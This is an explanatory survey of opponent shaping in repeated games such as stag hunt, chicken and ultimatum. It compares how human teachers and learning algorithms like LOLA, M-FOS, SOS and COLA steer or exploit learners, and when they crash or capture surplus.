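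Every agent in the simulation used the same method, so there was no separate learner whose gain or loss could be measured. Part of the extra wealth came from avoiding waste. The PPO agents spent more on climate protection than the Advantage Alignment agents and ended with the same climate risk, which does not look like free riding. According to the paper, the method favours cooperation because an agent's estimate of its own prospects lags behind its improving play early in training. Its recent advantages therefore look positive, and the shaping term rewards whatever helps the others. For a while this works much like training every agent on the sum of all payoffs. Yet agents trained directly on that sum stopped finding the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment kept finding it with up to ten agents.

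## Can a shaper lead a learner to the better equilibrium in a stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a shaper has to keep rewarding cooperation, because the learner would defect as soon as the rewards stopped. In a stag hunt, she only has to get him to start cooperating. Once he expects her to hunt stag, his best choice is to hunt stag too, and neither of them has a reason to switch.

She also cannot profit at his expense in the long run. In the first section's game, both players get 4 if they hunt stag and 2 if they hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Her best payoff is therefore 4, which she gets only when he also gets 4, and every other outcome gives her at least 1 point less. If she averages 3.9, at most a tenth of the rounds had another outcome, so he averages at least 3.6.

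### Payoff dominance against risk dominance

In the first lunch game, no transfer is possible even while one colleague is teaching the other. In the stag hunt, the players get different payoffs when they choose differently. Both prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is the better choice for each player only if the other does so with a probability above 2/3.

Two naive learners often lack that confidence. If they take small steps of equal size, they end up hunting stag only if their starting probabilities of hunting stag add up to more than 4/3. With random starting points, that happens 2/9 of the time, or 22%. The other pairs end up hunting hare, and the average payoff across all pairs is 2.44. A shaper who could bring every learner to stag would add about 1.56 to each player's average. In a stag hunt with a threshold of 80%, only 8% of naive pairs would reach stag.

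People may start out more optimistic than risk dominance predicts. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, found that the payoff-dominant equilibrium predicted people's first choices in a well-known set of coordination experiments better than the risk-dominant one did. But learners can still drift to hare after a few disappointments.

### What teaching costs, and who pays

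Suppose the learner tracks how often the shaper has hunted each animal and best-responds to those frequencies. He starts as if he had already seen her hunt hare three times. The shaper hunts stag every round.

After six rounds he has counted six stags and three imagined hares, a stag frequency of exactly 2/3. He is then indifferent, and we assume he stays with hare. After seven rounds the frequency is 7/10, and he switches to stag. She has earned 0 in each of those seven rounds instead of the 2 she would have earned by hunting hare with him, so she is 14 points behind. From then on she earns 4 per round instead of 2, so she breaks even after seven more rounds.

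Compared with both playing hare, the learner gains from the start. He earns 3 instead of 2 while she teaches him and 4 afterwards, so he is 21 points ahead by the time she breaks even. She also gains if the game goes on long enough, but she always gains less than he does.

In the lunch game, the same kind of learner expects to do better in the sun once he thinks his colleague will sit there with probability above 1/3. Two days of his colleague sitting in the sun are therefore enough to outweigh three imagined days in the shade. Both colleagues lose equally, 1 point on each of those two days, and both gain 1 point a day afterwards.

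### Why patient players should end up with stag

*Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) provides a theoretical basis for teaching in every two-player common-interest game, including the stag hunt. Repetition alone does not ensure that players reach the better equilibrium, because both can hunt hare forever without either gaining by deviating. Aumann and Sorin therefore assume that each player is nearly sure the other is rational, but allows a small chance that the other is a machine that follows a fixed rule and remembers only a limited number of past moves. The possible rules must include all the simplest ones, such as always hunting stag and always hunting hare.

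As the game gets longer and the doubt gets smaller, every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes then gives both players close to their best payoff. In the stag hunt the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which both players always hunt hare.
2. One of them could hunt stag every round instead. Her partner knows that a rational player would not do this in the supposed equilibrium, so he concludes that he is facing a machine.
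3. He can work out which machine it is at a limited cost, because it soon forgets whatever he tries.
4. He finds that it always hunts stag, so he hunts stag too.
5. Over a long game she earns nearly 4 a round instead of 2. She would therefore have deviated, and the supposed equilibrium was not one.

The assumptions do not favour stag, since they equally allow machines that always hunt hare. By contrast, David Kreps and three colleagues in 1982 derived cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat. Aumann and Sorin remark that tit-for-tat is both an assumption and a conclusion of that theorem.

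The conditions are still narrow. If a machine could punish a deviation forever, the partner might not dare to experiment, and Aumann and Sorin construct a game in which this fear keeps both players at a payoff of 2 when 3 is available. The result also fails if players randomize. A game that pays each player 1 in one cell and 0 in all the others then has equilibria at nearly every average payoff between 0 and 1.

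Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong modelled teachers more directly in 2002. Some of their players only adapt to experience, while others use the same learning rule to forecast the adaptive players' reactions and choose their own moves accordingly.

### Teaching in the laboratory

Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games*, tested whether people teach more when teaching earns them more. In Paris, 30 to 40 people played each of four stag hunts for 20 rounds in fixed pairs. In all four games, stag was the better choice only if the partner was more than 80% likely to play stag. Before every choice, players stated how likely they thought their partner was to make each move. A player counts here as teaching if they played stag when their stated beliefs made hare the better choice.

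The games differed only in the row player's payoffs. The table shows how much the row player lost in a round by hunting stag when the partner hunted hare, compared with also hunting hare, and how much that player gained per round if both moved to stag. The counts of pairs that settled on each equilibrium come from a later analysis, *Convergence* (Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, 2012).

| Gain from reaching stag | Cost of hunting stag alone | Row players' choices that were teaching | Pairs settling on stag | Pairs settling on hare |
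|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 38% | 9 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| 28 | 12 | 26% | 6 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 23% | 8 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| 8 | 12 | 17% | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Row players taught most where one round of success gained them seven times what a round of teaching lost them, and least where it gained them two thirds as much as they lost. The column players, whose payoffs were the same in every game, taught in 18% to 24% of their choices, even though they lost 32 by hunting stag alone and gained only 13 from success. With so few pairs per game, some of the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance. The drop in row players' teaching from 38% to 23% or 17% is statistically significant, while the drop to 26% is borderline.

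Teaching often fails, seemingly more because learners are slow than because teachers are impatient. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues had 64 students in New York play two games with three moves each for 20 rounds. Unlike a stag hunt, each game had only one pure-strategy equilibrium, so it was clear what a teacher would teach. In one game 17 of 32 pairs settled on it, and in the other 16 did. In most successful pairs, one player moved to the equilibrium first and waited just over three rounds on average for the other. In failed attempts, the teacher waited longer, 5.6 rounds on average, before giving up.

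The researchers also estimated how quickly each player forgot, using a measure called γ. Each round counts γ times as much as the one after it, so at 0 only the last round matters and at 1 all rounds count equally. In one of the games, γ averaged 0.56 for followers who were successfully taught and 0.85 for players in pairs that never settled. In the stag hunt used here, a learner with a long habit of hare would need two rounds of teaching if his γ were 0.56 and seven if it were 0.85. A teacher who gave up after five or six rounds would win over the first learner but stop one or two rounds too early for the second.

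### Paying the learner to hunt stag

If the shaper can hand over points, she can get the learner to hunt stag right away instead of waiting for him to become confident that she will. The learner with three imagined hares would need a bonus of just over 2 to hunt stag in the first round. Once he has seen her hunt stag, 1.25 is enough, then 0.8, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.13 in the following rounds, and soon he needs nothing. The bonuses add up to about 5 points, and in return she earns 4 per round from the first round.

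With the payments, after seven rounds she is 9 points ahead of where she would be if both had hunted hare, and he is 19 ahead. Without them, she would be 14 behind and he would be 7 ahead. The payments transfer points from her to him, but they also spare both of them seven rounds in which she would have hunted stag alone.

A third party could steer two learners at once in a similar way, by promising 3 points to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag then beats hare by exactly 1 point whatever the other player does, so a learner's regret equals the number of rounds in which he hunts hare. If both use multiplicative weights with a well-chosen step size, each hunts hare in at most about 118 of 10,000 rounds. The third party therefore pays at most about 700 points, or 0.07 a round, while each player earns nearly 2 points a round more than at the hare equilibrium. Over a million rounds the payment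 falls below 0.01 a round, because none is due when both players hunt stag, and they do so more often as they learn.

Both schemes rely on knowing the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study a shaper who knows only her own. They prove that there are two games with the same payoffs for her such that, whatever method she uses, some no-regret learner will keep her below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of them. She can do better if she knows something about the learner, for example that he has only two actions and always moves towards a higher payoff. She can then use a small share of the game to find out what he responds to, and commit to a strategy afterwards.

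A shaper who is sure that the game is a stag hunt doesn't need to know the learner's threshold, because hunting stag every round works at any threshold. But if he earned 5 instead of 3 from hunting hare while she hunted stag, he would never join her. Her own payoffs would look the same, so for a long time she couldn't tell him apart from a slow learner. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues found that when people could see only their own payoffs, the share of equilibrium moves in the first ten rounds fell from 57% to 29% in one game and from 46% to 19% in the other.

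### Impatience and noise

Teaching benefits the shaper only if her later gains outweigh her early losses. In the example with seven rounds of teaching, she loses 2 points a round while teaching and gains 2 points in every round after that. If a point next round is worth d points now, teaching is worthwhile only if d⁷ is above 1/2, or d above about 0.91. If the game has a known end, there must also be more than 14 rounds left when she starts teaching. With a learner who switches after two rounds, d only has to be above about 0.71.

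Teaching is harder when the learner sometimes misreads the shaper's move. If he mistakes a stag for a hare in 10% of rounds, he needs about nine rounds on average instead of seven. At 20% he needs 16, and at a third or more he never becomes confident enough to hunt stag, however long she persists. In a riskier stag hunt, teaching fails at a much lower error rate. With a threshold of 80%, it takes 13 rounds without errors and 25 with errors in 10% of rounds, and it fails when errors reach 20%.

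Uncertainty about the payoffs has a related effect even between rational players. *Fast Equilibrium Selection* describes a 1993 result by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which two players each get a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs. However small the inaccuracy, reasoning about what the other might have seen leads both players to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which here is for both to hunt hare.

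### One teacher among many learners

Suppose 20 people meet in random pairs each round. One of them, the teacher, always hunts stag, and the other 19 are learners who start out hunting hare. If each learner best-responds to what his last partner did, the teacher eventually converts everyone. When a learner hunting stag meets one hunting hare, they swap actions in the next round, so the number of stag hunters stays the same. When the teacher meets a hare hunter, he switches to stag and she doesn't change, so the number rises by one. She needs 19 such meetings, which takes about 67 rounds on average. The learners share the losses from hunting stag alone, because each new convert may be paired with a hare hunter.

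If each learner goes by his last two partners, the teacher makes almost no progress. A learner hunts stag only if both partners did, since one out of two is below the threshold of 2/3. The teacher meets the same learner twice in a row only about once in 19 rounds, and the learner goes back to hare as soon as he meets someone else. A lone hare hunter among 19 stag hunters spreads hare hunting much more easily. Each partner he meets hunts hare for two rounds and can lead two others to do the same, so the number of hare hunters nearly doubles every round at first.

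Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, studied this sort of contagion by adding one rational player to a large population whose members learn from their own past matches. The rational player sometimes does best to sacrifice points now to start the contagion. In games with two moves per player, however, contagion favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, so in a stag hunt like the one here it works against the teacher.

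People seem to see that it isn't worth teaching a partner they won't meet again. When Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues gave players a new partner every round, the share of equilibrium moves in one game fell from 46% to 15% in the first ten rounds and to 6% by the end of 60. In their other game, players did reach the equilibrium, but slowly, apparently by working out step by step which moves were never worth making.

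A player who is large compared with the rest can influence them all at once instead of persuading them one at a time. Rangan (2026), in *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects*, models a neighbourhood where homes become more valuable as more are built, because shops and transit follow the residents. If this effect is strong enough, there are two stable outcomes. Either few developers build and prices stay too low to attract others, or many build and prices are high enough to justify building. Rangan proves that a large developer who moves first always chooses to build at least as much as in the high outcome, whatever the small developers would do afterwards, and this eliminates the low outcome.

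Not everyone gains. The large developer takes the cheapest sites, and at the high level of supply the remaining ones cost more to build on than a home sells for, so the small developers build nothing. In either of the other outcomes, the owners of the cheap sites would have made a profit. Total welfare is still higher than in the low outcome, but it stays below the best attainable level because no developer can charge existing residents for the benefits new homes bring them. The model has no data behind it, but Rangan suggests it could explain why looser building rules in Auckland led to an estimated 20,000 extra homes in five years while a similar reform in Chicago had no such effect.

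### When the players prefer different equilibria

In the second lunch story, where he dislikes the sun, the colleagues still want to eat together, but she gets 2 in the sun and 1 in the shade, while he gets 1 in the sun and 2 in the shade. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. If he starts with three imagined days in the shade and she keeps choosing the sun, he switches once he puts the chance of meeting her there above 2/3. That is the same threshold as in the stag hunt, so teaching him again takes seven rounds and she again breaks even after fourteen.

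| Game | Rounds of teaching | Change per round while teaching (shaper, learner) | Change per round afterwards | Total change after 14 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lunch game | 2 | −1, −1 | +1, +1 | +10, +10 |
| Stag hunt | 7 | −2, +1 | +2, +2 | 0, +21 |
| Battle of the sexes | 7 | −1, −2 | +1, −1 | 0, −21 |

The learner responds the same way in the last two games but ends up 21 points ahead in one and 21 behind in the other. After he has switched, the shaper's gain in the battle of the sexes is pure transfer.

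If both players try to teach, they fail to coordinate. Aumann and Sorin show that their theorem breaks down here for this reason. Each player could try to force the other to give in by pretending to be a machine that always insists on its own favourite, but both cannot succeed. If every machine that remembers one round is possible, the game is long, and each player thinks the other is unlikely to be a machine, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

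Antoine Terracol and Jonathan Vaksmann saw the same struggle in an experiment whose data Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues re-examined. Seventeen pairs played a game with three equilibria: each player's favourite and a compromise with the highest total payoff. Only three pairs had settled on one after 20 rounds, and nine had after 30. Five of these reached the row player's favourite, four the column player's, and none the compromise. The compromise was at a disadvantage because each player had another move that did at least as well whatever the other chose. But the players also mostly tried to teach each other to play the equilibrium that suited themselves, and the more stubborn teacher in a pair tended to succeed.

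## Who captures the surplus in chicken, and when do both players crash?

Two stubborn teachers miss a lunch together in the battle of the sexes, but in chicken they crash. With the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used, the two scores sum to zero unless the drivers crash and lose 100 each. Two naive learners already average 0 each in this game, so a shaper can't raise the total. She can only take points from the learner or cause crashes.

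Going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver is more than 99% likely to swerve. A shaper can teach a learner to swerve, but two shapers may each try to teach the other to swerve.

### Hawk-dove

Biologists use a similar game, hawk-dove, to describe two animals that contest a piece of food. Each can fight for it or be willing to share. In the usual version, a fighter takes from a sharer exactly what the two would otherwise have divided, so the total is the same either way. The result changes if the chase spoils some of the food, as in this example:

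| | Share | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Fight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

As in chicken, each animal does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. But sharing now has the highest total, 6, compared with 5 when only one fights. A shaper who always fights until the learner gives way gets 4, and the learner gets 1. Compared with sharing, the shaper gains 1 (dS = 1), the learner loses 2 (dL = −2), and the total falls by 1 (dW = −1).

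Two naive learners, however, would not have shared. One would end up fighting and the other yielding, for an average of 2.5 each if both are equally likely to win. Compared with that baseline, the shaper's gain of 1.5 is purely a transfer from the learner. She could instead have created surplus by copying the learner's last move. A patient learner would then do best to share, because he averages 3 by sharing but only 2.5 by alternating between the two moves. Both players would gain 0.5 over the baseline, but she earns 1 point more by making him yield.

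### Why two learning-aware drivers go straight

A LOLA agent treats the other player as a naive learner whose next step it can influence. In a single round of chicken, let p be the LOLA agent's probability of going straight and q the other driver's. The agent's average payoff is p − q − 100pq. With the rule that Foerster and colleagues derived, the slope of its payoff as p changes is

$$1 - 100q + 100\,\delta\,(1 + 100p),$$

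where δ is the step size the agent assumes for the other driver. A naive learner's slope has only the first two terms. The last term is the shaping term. It is always positive, because a naive learner would respond to a more aggressive opponent by swerving more often.

Suppose both drivers go straight half the time and δ is 0.1. The naive part of the slope is −49 and the shaping term is 510, so the slope is 461. If the agent's own step size is also 0.1, a single update raises its probability of going straight to 1. The rule predicts that each percentage point the agent adds to this probability will take ten points off the other driver's. But the other driver is also a LOLA agent, so it makes the same calculation and goes straight too. Even when both always go straight and lose 100 in every round, the slope is 911. The rule doesn't use the other driver's actual behavior to correct its prediction,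 so neither agent starts to swerve. This happens to about 92% of pairs that start at random.

Lu and colleagues found something close to this in their experiments, where strategies are more complex. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each per round. When only one driver goes straight, the two payoffs cancel out, so the pair's loss must come from crashes, and a loss this large implies that they crashed in about 86% of play. Their combined payoff was about 172 points a round lower than that of two naive learners. LOLA had earned 0.94 a round against a naive learner, which gave way as predicted.

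The result depends heavily on the size of the assumed step. If δ and the agents' own step size are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the slope becomes 2 + 100(p − q). The gap between the two drivers then triples with every update, so the one who starts out more aggressive soon always goes straight and the other always swerves. There are few crashes unless the two start out almost equally aggressive.

That may partly explain why a second tournament had a much milder result. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) reports −1.64 for each of two LOLA agents in chicken. If the payoff for a crash was −100 there too, they crashed in less than 2% of play. Two LOLA agents therefore do not always crash, and the 86% figure applies to one particular set-up.

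### The opening move

M-FOS looks a hundred learning steps ahead, so it could in principle find a way to beat LOLA. In the first version of this match it lost, averaging −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. M-FOS started with a random strategy and could not choose its own until the second step. By then LOLA had made its first update, and Lu and colleagues observed that one update against most random strategies makes LOLA very likely to go straight. LOLA then kept going straight whatever its opponent did, so M-FOS's best response was to swerve.

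When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening strategy too, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5. These scores are consistent with M-FOS going straight at every step and LOLA giving way after the first. LOLA's starting strategy is random and goes straight about half the time, so M-FOS would average −49.5 in the first step. It would then gain 1 in each of the remaining 99 steps, for an average of 0.495 over all 100. LOLA's average would be −1.495.

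Going straight in the first step is better than giving way only if the match lasts longer than about 25 steps, because over T steps it earns about T − 50.5 points, while giving way earns about −T. The aggressive opening also reduces the total surplus from −0.07 a round, when M-FOS yields, to −1.00, because the drivers crash about once in 200 rounds instead of once in 3,000. M-FOS gains 1.44 a round from learning its opening, and LOLA loses 2.37.

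The opening has value on its own. M-MAML, a simpler method that Lu and colleagues built as a comparison, learns only a starting strategy and then updates like a naive learner. It averaged −0.42 against LOLA, less than half the loss of an M-FOS agent that could not choose its opening.

### Choosing whether to shape

For such matches, Hutter treats the choice of learning method as a move in a game between the people who deploy the agents. The payoffs are the scores from Lu and colleagues' tournament. Each cell below gives the row method's average score against the column method, with the score after M-FOS learned its opening in brackets.

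| | Naive learner | LOLA | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 0 | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| **LOLA** | 0.94 | −85.96 | 0.87 (−1.5) |
| **M-FOS** | 0.97 | −0.94 (0.5) | −0.01 |

If each player can choose only naive learning or LOLA, that choice is itself a game of chicken with almost the same payoffs as the original. Deploying LOLA corresponds to going straight. It yields 0.94 instead of 0 against a naive learner, but −85.96 instead of −0.97 against LOLA. In the two pure equilibria, one side shapes and the other does not. In the mixed equilibrium, each side deploys LOLA with a probability of 0.94/85.93, or about 1.1%.

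So moving the decision from the drivers to their owners does not solve the problem. An owner who announces a LOLA agent first, and cannot withdraw it, has in effect visibly committed to not swerving. If both owners commit to LOLA agents, both agents crash.

Adding M-FOS changes which choices are stable. If M-FOS cannot learn its opening, LOLA and M-FOS are the best choices against each other, so one side again wins and the other yields. If M-FOS can learn its opening, LOLA would get −1.5 against it, while another M-FOS agent would get −0.01, assuming its score stays the same. Both sides then do best to deploy M-FOS, and the crash almost disappears. This stability may fail in practice because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against each opponent in turn, and an owner who does not know which method the other side will deploy cannot prepare the right agent.

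The average of −0.01 for two M-FOS agents also doesn't show who captured the surplus. It would be the same if both usually swerved or if the winner varied from match to match.

In Hutter's experiments, the agents can partly predict each other. Each agent learns how often to act on its prediction of the other's move, how to respond to each predicted move, and what to do otherwise. To stop the agents predicting each other's predictions forever, each must ignore its prediction at least once in a thousand moves. When these agents also anticipated each other's learning, they reliably came to cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken they could end up with the worst outcome for both. Being predictable helps a cooperator, who can make her cooperation conditional on the other player's. In chicken it also helps an aggressor, because an opponent who predicts that she will go straight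 does best to swerve.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) proposed the first repair. It illustrates the problem with two cyclists facing opposite directions on a tandem. They push with forces x and y, with negative numbers meaning that they pedal backwards. The first cyclist's payoff is 2x − (x + y)² and the second's is 2y − (x + y)², so each wants to push forwards, but both suffer unless their forces nearly cancel out.

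Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their payoffs add up to 0. Each LOLA agent pushes harder because it predicts that the other cyclist will ease off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Two LOLA agents with a step size of 0.1 settle where x + y = 4/3 and average −4/9 each.

The same push benefits a LOLA agent when its opponent is a naive learner. At the same step size, x + y settles at 1.125, but at each step the LOLA agent pushes 0.025 harder and the naive learner eases off by 0.025. The LOLA agent's payoff rises by 0.05 a step and the learner's falls by 0.05, for as long as they continue.

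Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, weakens the shaping term when it seems likely to do harm. It combines two simpler updates. The first is LookAhead, which predicts the other player's next step but treats that step as given. The second is LOLA's shaping term, which SOS multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 that it recalculates at every step:

1. If full shaping would push the update against LookAhead's direction, SOS lowers the number until the two agree.
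2. If the players' naive slopes are already small, SOS shrinks the number further, towards zero as the slopes vanish. The agents can then come to rest where naive learners would.

Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS settles at a stable resting point of the original game if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. In the tandem game, two SOS agents averaged 0. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents learned tit-for-tat about as reliably as LOLA agents.

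Those results do not carry over to every game. Willi, Letcher and others tested SOS on chicken, and two SOS agents crashed when each assumed a large step size for the other. The convergence proof covers only small steps, and even then it shows that the agents settle, not which driver has to yield.

LOLA can also exploit SOS, the method that repairs it, as it did when Hutter matched the two on the tandem game. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but LOLA earned more than SOS against either opponent. Owners choosing between these methods therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and without an agreement both would choose LOLA. In chicken, the incentive to choose LOLA is limited because it is a terrible choice against another LOLA agent that will not back down.

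### COLA

One could correct LOLA's false assumption by supposing that the other player uses LOLA too, then that the other player supposes the same, and so on. This gives a series of methods called higher-order LOLA (HOLA). The predictions do not always converge. On the tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted steps roughly double with each extra level of reasoning.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, look directly for a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly. They write the condition for the first player as

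$$f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) = -\alpha\,\nabla_1 L^1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big),$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the two players' updates, L¹ is the first player's loss and α is the step size, which they call the look-ahead rate. The second player has a matching equation. Each update must be the best small step for its player, given the step that the other will really take. COLA (Consistent LOLA) trains two neural networks, one for each update, to make the difference between the two sides of each equation as small as possible. It then uses the trained networks to update the players' strategies.

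Willi and colleagues tested COLA on chicken with the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used. The table shows how pairs using the same method behaved at high look-ahead rates in chicken and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. "Approximate" LOLA treats the other player's effect as linear, as Foerster and colleagues did, while "exact" LOLA does not. Competitive gradient descent (CGD) anticipates the other player's step without trying to shape it.

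| Method | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, approximate | Crash | Tit-for-tat |
| LOLA, exact | Swerve | Tit-for-tat |
| SOS | Crash | Tit-for-tat |
| CGD | Swerve | Mutual defection |
| HOLA | Swerve | Learning diverges, with heavy losses |
| COLA | Swerve | Close to full cooperation |

COLA did well in both games, but correct predictions do not seem to be what prevented the crash. At a look-ahead rate of 1, Willi and colleagues measured a mismatch between predicted and actual updates of 0.01 for COLA and 2,429 for LOLA. Fourth-order HOLA had a mismatch of 46,637, and its agents still swerved. Agents using exact LOLA also swerved, although it makes the same false assumption about the other driver as approximate LOLA. Lu and colleagues also write LOLA's rule in the exact form, but their agents crashed, so the form of the rule does not fully explain the difference either.

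Cyclists on the tandem can correctly predict each other's reactions and still push too hard, so correct predictions don't prevent arrogance. With a look-ahead rate of 1, one pair of consistent rules has each cyclist change force by −(x + y − 2)/2. They come to rest where x + y = 2 and average −2 each, whereas naive learners average 0. Willi and colleagues prove that at any look-ahead rate, linear consistent updates can preserve at most one of the tandem's stable resting points. They call arrogance a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

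COLA needs to know the other player's payoffs and strategy. In chicken, its training struggled to find matching updates at look-ahead rates of 0.05 and 0.1, leaving mismatches of 0.06 and 0.70. COLA agents swerved when they played each other, but a driver who swerves against an approximate LOLA agent that never backs down still loses a point every round.

### Looking further ahead

Cooijmans and colleagues make the agent look further ahead with a method called MeVa. It estimates the *meta-value* of a pair of strategies, which is the payoff now plus the discounted payoffs at all later stages of learning. The agent follows the slope of this estimate, which accounts for both players' future updates. Two MeVa agents averaged −0.08 each in chicken, compared with −1.64 for two LOLA agents in the same tournament. Looking far ahead gives an agent more reason to avoid a crash, since the losses continue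 until one side yields, but it doesn't determine who should yield. In the same tournament, LOLA beat M-FOS by 0.79 to −1.16, even though M-FOS looks much further ahead.

More levels of reasoning may not help either. In MBOM, an agent imagines, over several rounds, how its opponent will respond to the agent's reasoning. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in chicken this process settles on an equilibrium in which one particular driver yields.

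The chicken game that Garcia Segura and colleagues used with language models is a milder version of the problem. Again the shaper can only take value from the other driver or destroy it, but each driver loses only 5 in a crash, so going straight is worthwhile if the other driver has at least a 6/7 chance (about 86%) of swerving. Early in training, ShapeLLM's shaper began swerving much less often, and the naive learner gave way. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not match two shapers with each other. If both had learned to go straight every time, each would have received −5 a round, compared with the average of 2 that naive learners received.

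## Can a learner be conditioned to accept low offers?

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a fixed sum, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. An accepted offer therefore only divides the sum, while a refusal destroys it, much as a crash destroys value in the game of chicken.

Suppose the pie is 10, the proposer is a shaper and the responder is a learner. The learner always accepts an even offer, so each can have 5 a round. At first he accepts an offer of 2 only half the time, but the probability rises by 0.05 each time the shaper makes it. The table shows average payoffs if she offers 2 in every round.

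| Round | Chance that he accepts | Shaper | Learner | Pie destroyed | Shaper's running total compared with even offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 55% | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.5 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 65% | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 | −1.6 |
| 5 | 70% | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 75% | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 95% | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 | +8.0 |
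| 11 | 100% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0 | +11.0 |

The proposer gives up 1.8 points in the first three rounds and recovers them by the sixth. Over the first ten rounds the learner loses 35.5 points, of which she gains 8 and his refusals destroy 27.5. From the eleventh round on, she gains 3 points a round and he loses 3, which is a pure transfer, so the 27.5 points are never recovered.

Both lose more when he learns more slowly. If his chance of accepting rises by only 0.01 each time, she needs 26 rounds to break even, and his refusals destroy 127.5 points before they stop.

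### Why refusals fade

The responder earns 2 by accepting an offer of 2 and nothing in that round by refusing it. Let *a* be the probability that he accepts an offer of 2, and *f* the probability that the proposer makes an even offer instead. His average payoff is 5f + 2(1 − f)a, so its slope in *a* is 2(1 − f), which is never negative. If she always offers 2, the slope is 2, and a naive learner with a step size of 0.025 raises *a* by 0.05 a round, as in the example.

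A no-regret learner also gives in. Each refusal adds 2 to his regret compared with always accepting. The earlier bound for multiplicative weights limits his regret to about 118 over 10,000 rounds, so he refuses at most 59 times and the shaper averages at least 7.95 per round.

She could also offer less than 2. A follower who best-responds accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who commits to the smallest possible offer gets nearly the whole pie. At least when every offer must be positive, this is also the game's only *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, meaning one in which every player's plan is a best response even after unexpected moves. But the game has many other Nash equilibria. For example, the responder may plan to refuse anything below 5 while the proposer always offers 5. He loses nothing by planning to refuse lower offers, because she never makes them.

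### Which player learns faster

The proposer in the example keeps offering 2 even while it earns her less than an even offer would. A naive proposer would instead follow her average payoff, 5*f* + 8(1 − *f*)*a*, where *f* is the share of her offers that are even and *a* is the probability that the responder accepts a low one. That payoff changes with *f* at a rate of 5 − 8*a*, so she moves towards even offers whenever *a* is below 5/8. The responder then receives fewer low offers and learns to accept them more slowly.

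Two naive learners are therefore in a race. Let η be the proposer's step size and ρ the responder's. When steps are small, the quantity

$$4\eta\left(a - \tfrac{5}{8}\right)^2 - \rho\,(1 - f)^2$$

stays constant until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. If *a* starts below 5/8 and the quantity is positive, the proposer stops making low offers before he has learned to accept them. If it is negative, he learns first and ends up accepting 2 every time. When both probabilities start at one half, the even split survives only if the proposer's step size is more than four times the responder's.

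The baseline for judging a shaper depends on how fast a naive proposer in her place would have learned. If the naive proposer would have learned fast enough to settle on even offers, shaping eventually leaves the learner with 3 fewer points a round. If the naive proposer would have learned more slowly, the learner would have ended up with 2 points a round anyway, and shaping only gets him there sooner.

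Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, found the same kind of race with a different learning rule. Each player has a number for each strategy, called its propensity, and plays the strategy with probability proportional to that number. The player then adds whatever the strategy earns to its propensity. A refused demand earns the proposer nothing, while an accepted moderate demand earns more than half the pie. The responder earns only slightly more by accepting a very low offer than by refusing it. Proposers therefore stop making extreme demands before responders have learned to accept them, and after that responders get little practice at accepting low offers.

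The amount a proposer risks also matters. Roth and Erev compare the ultimatum game with the best-shot game, in which two players pay for a shared good and only the larger contribution counts. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best to pay for the good alone, and the first earns \$3.70 while the second earns \$0.42. If the first player pays instead, the payoffs are reversed. When people knew each other's payoffs, every first player had learned to contribute nothing before the tenth round.

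In the best-shot game, a first player who contributes nothing loses only \$0.42 if the second player also contributes nothing, so contributing nothing is better once the second player is more than 11% likely to contribute. In the ultimatum example, an offer of 2 beats an even offer only if the responder is more than 62.5% likely to accept it. A learner is therefore much easier to push into the worse position in the best-shot game.

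### Mistakes that never die out

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studied large populations of proposers and responders who divide a pie of 40. Strategies that earn more than average become more common. A small share of each population also keeps picking up behaviour from some other game, and Gale and colleagues call this noise. The first simulations started with every offer and every minimum acceptable offer equally common.

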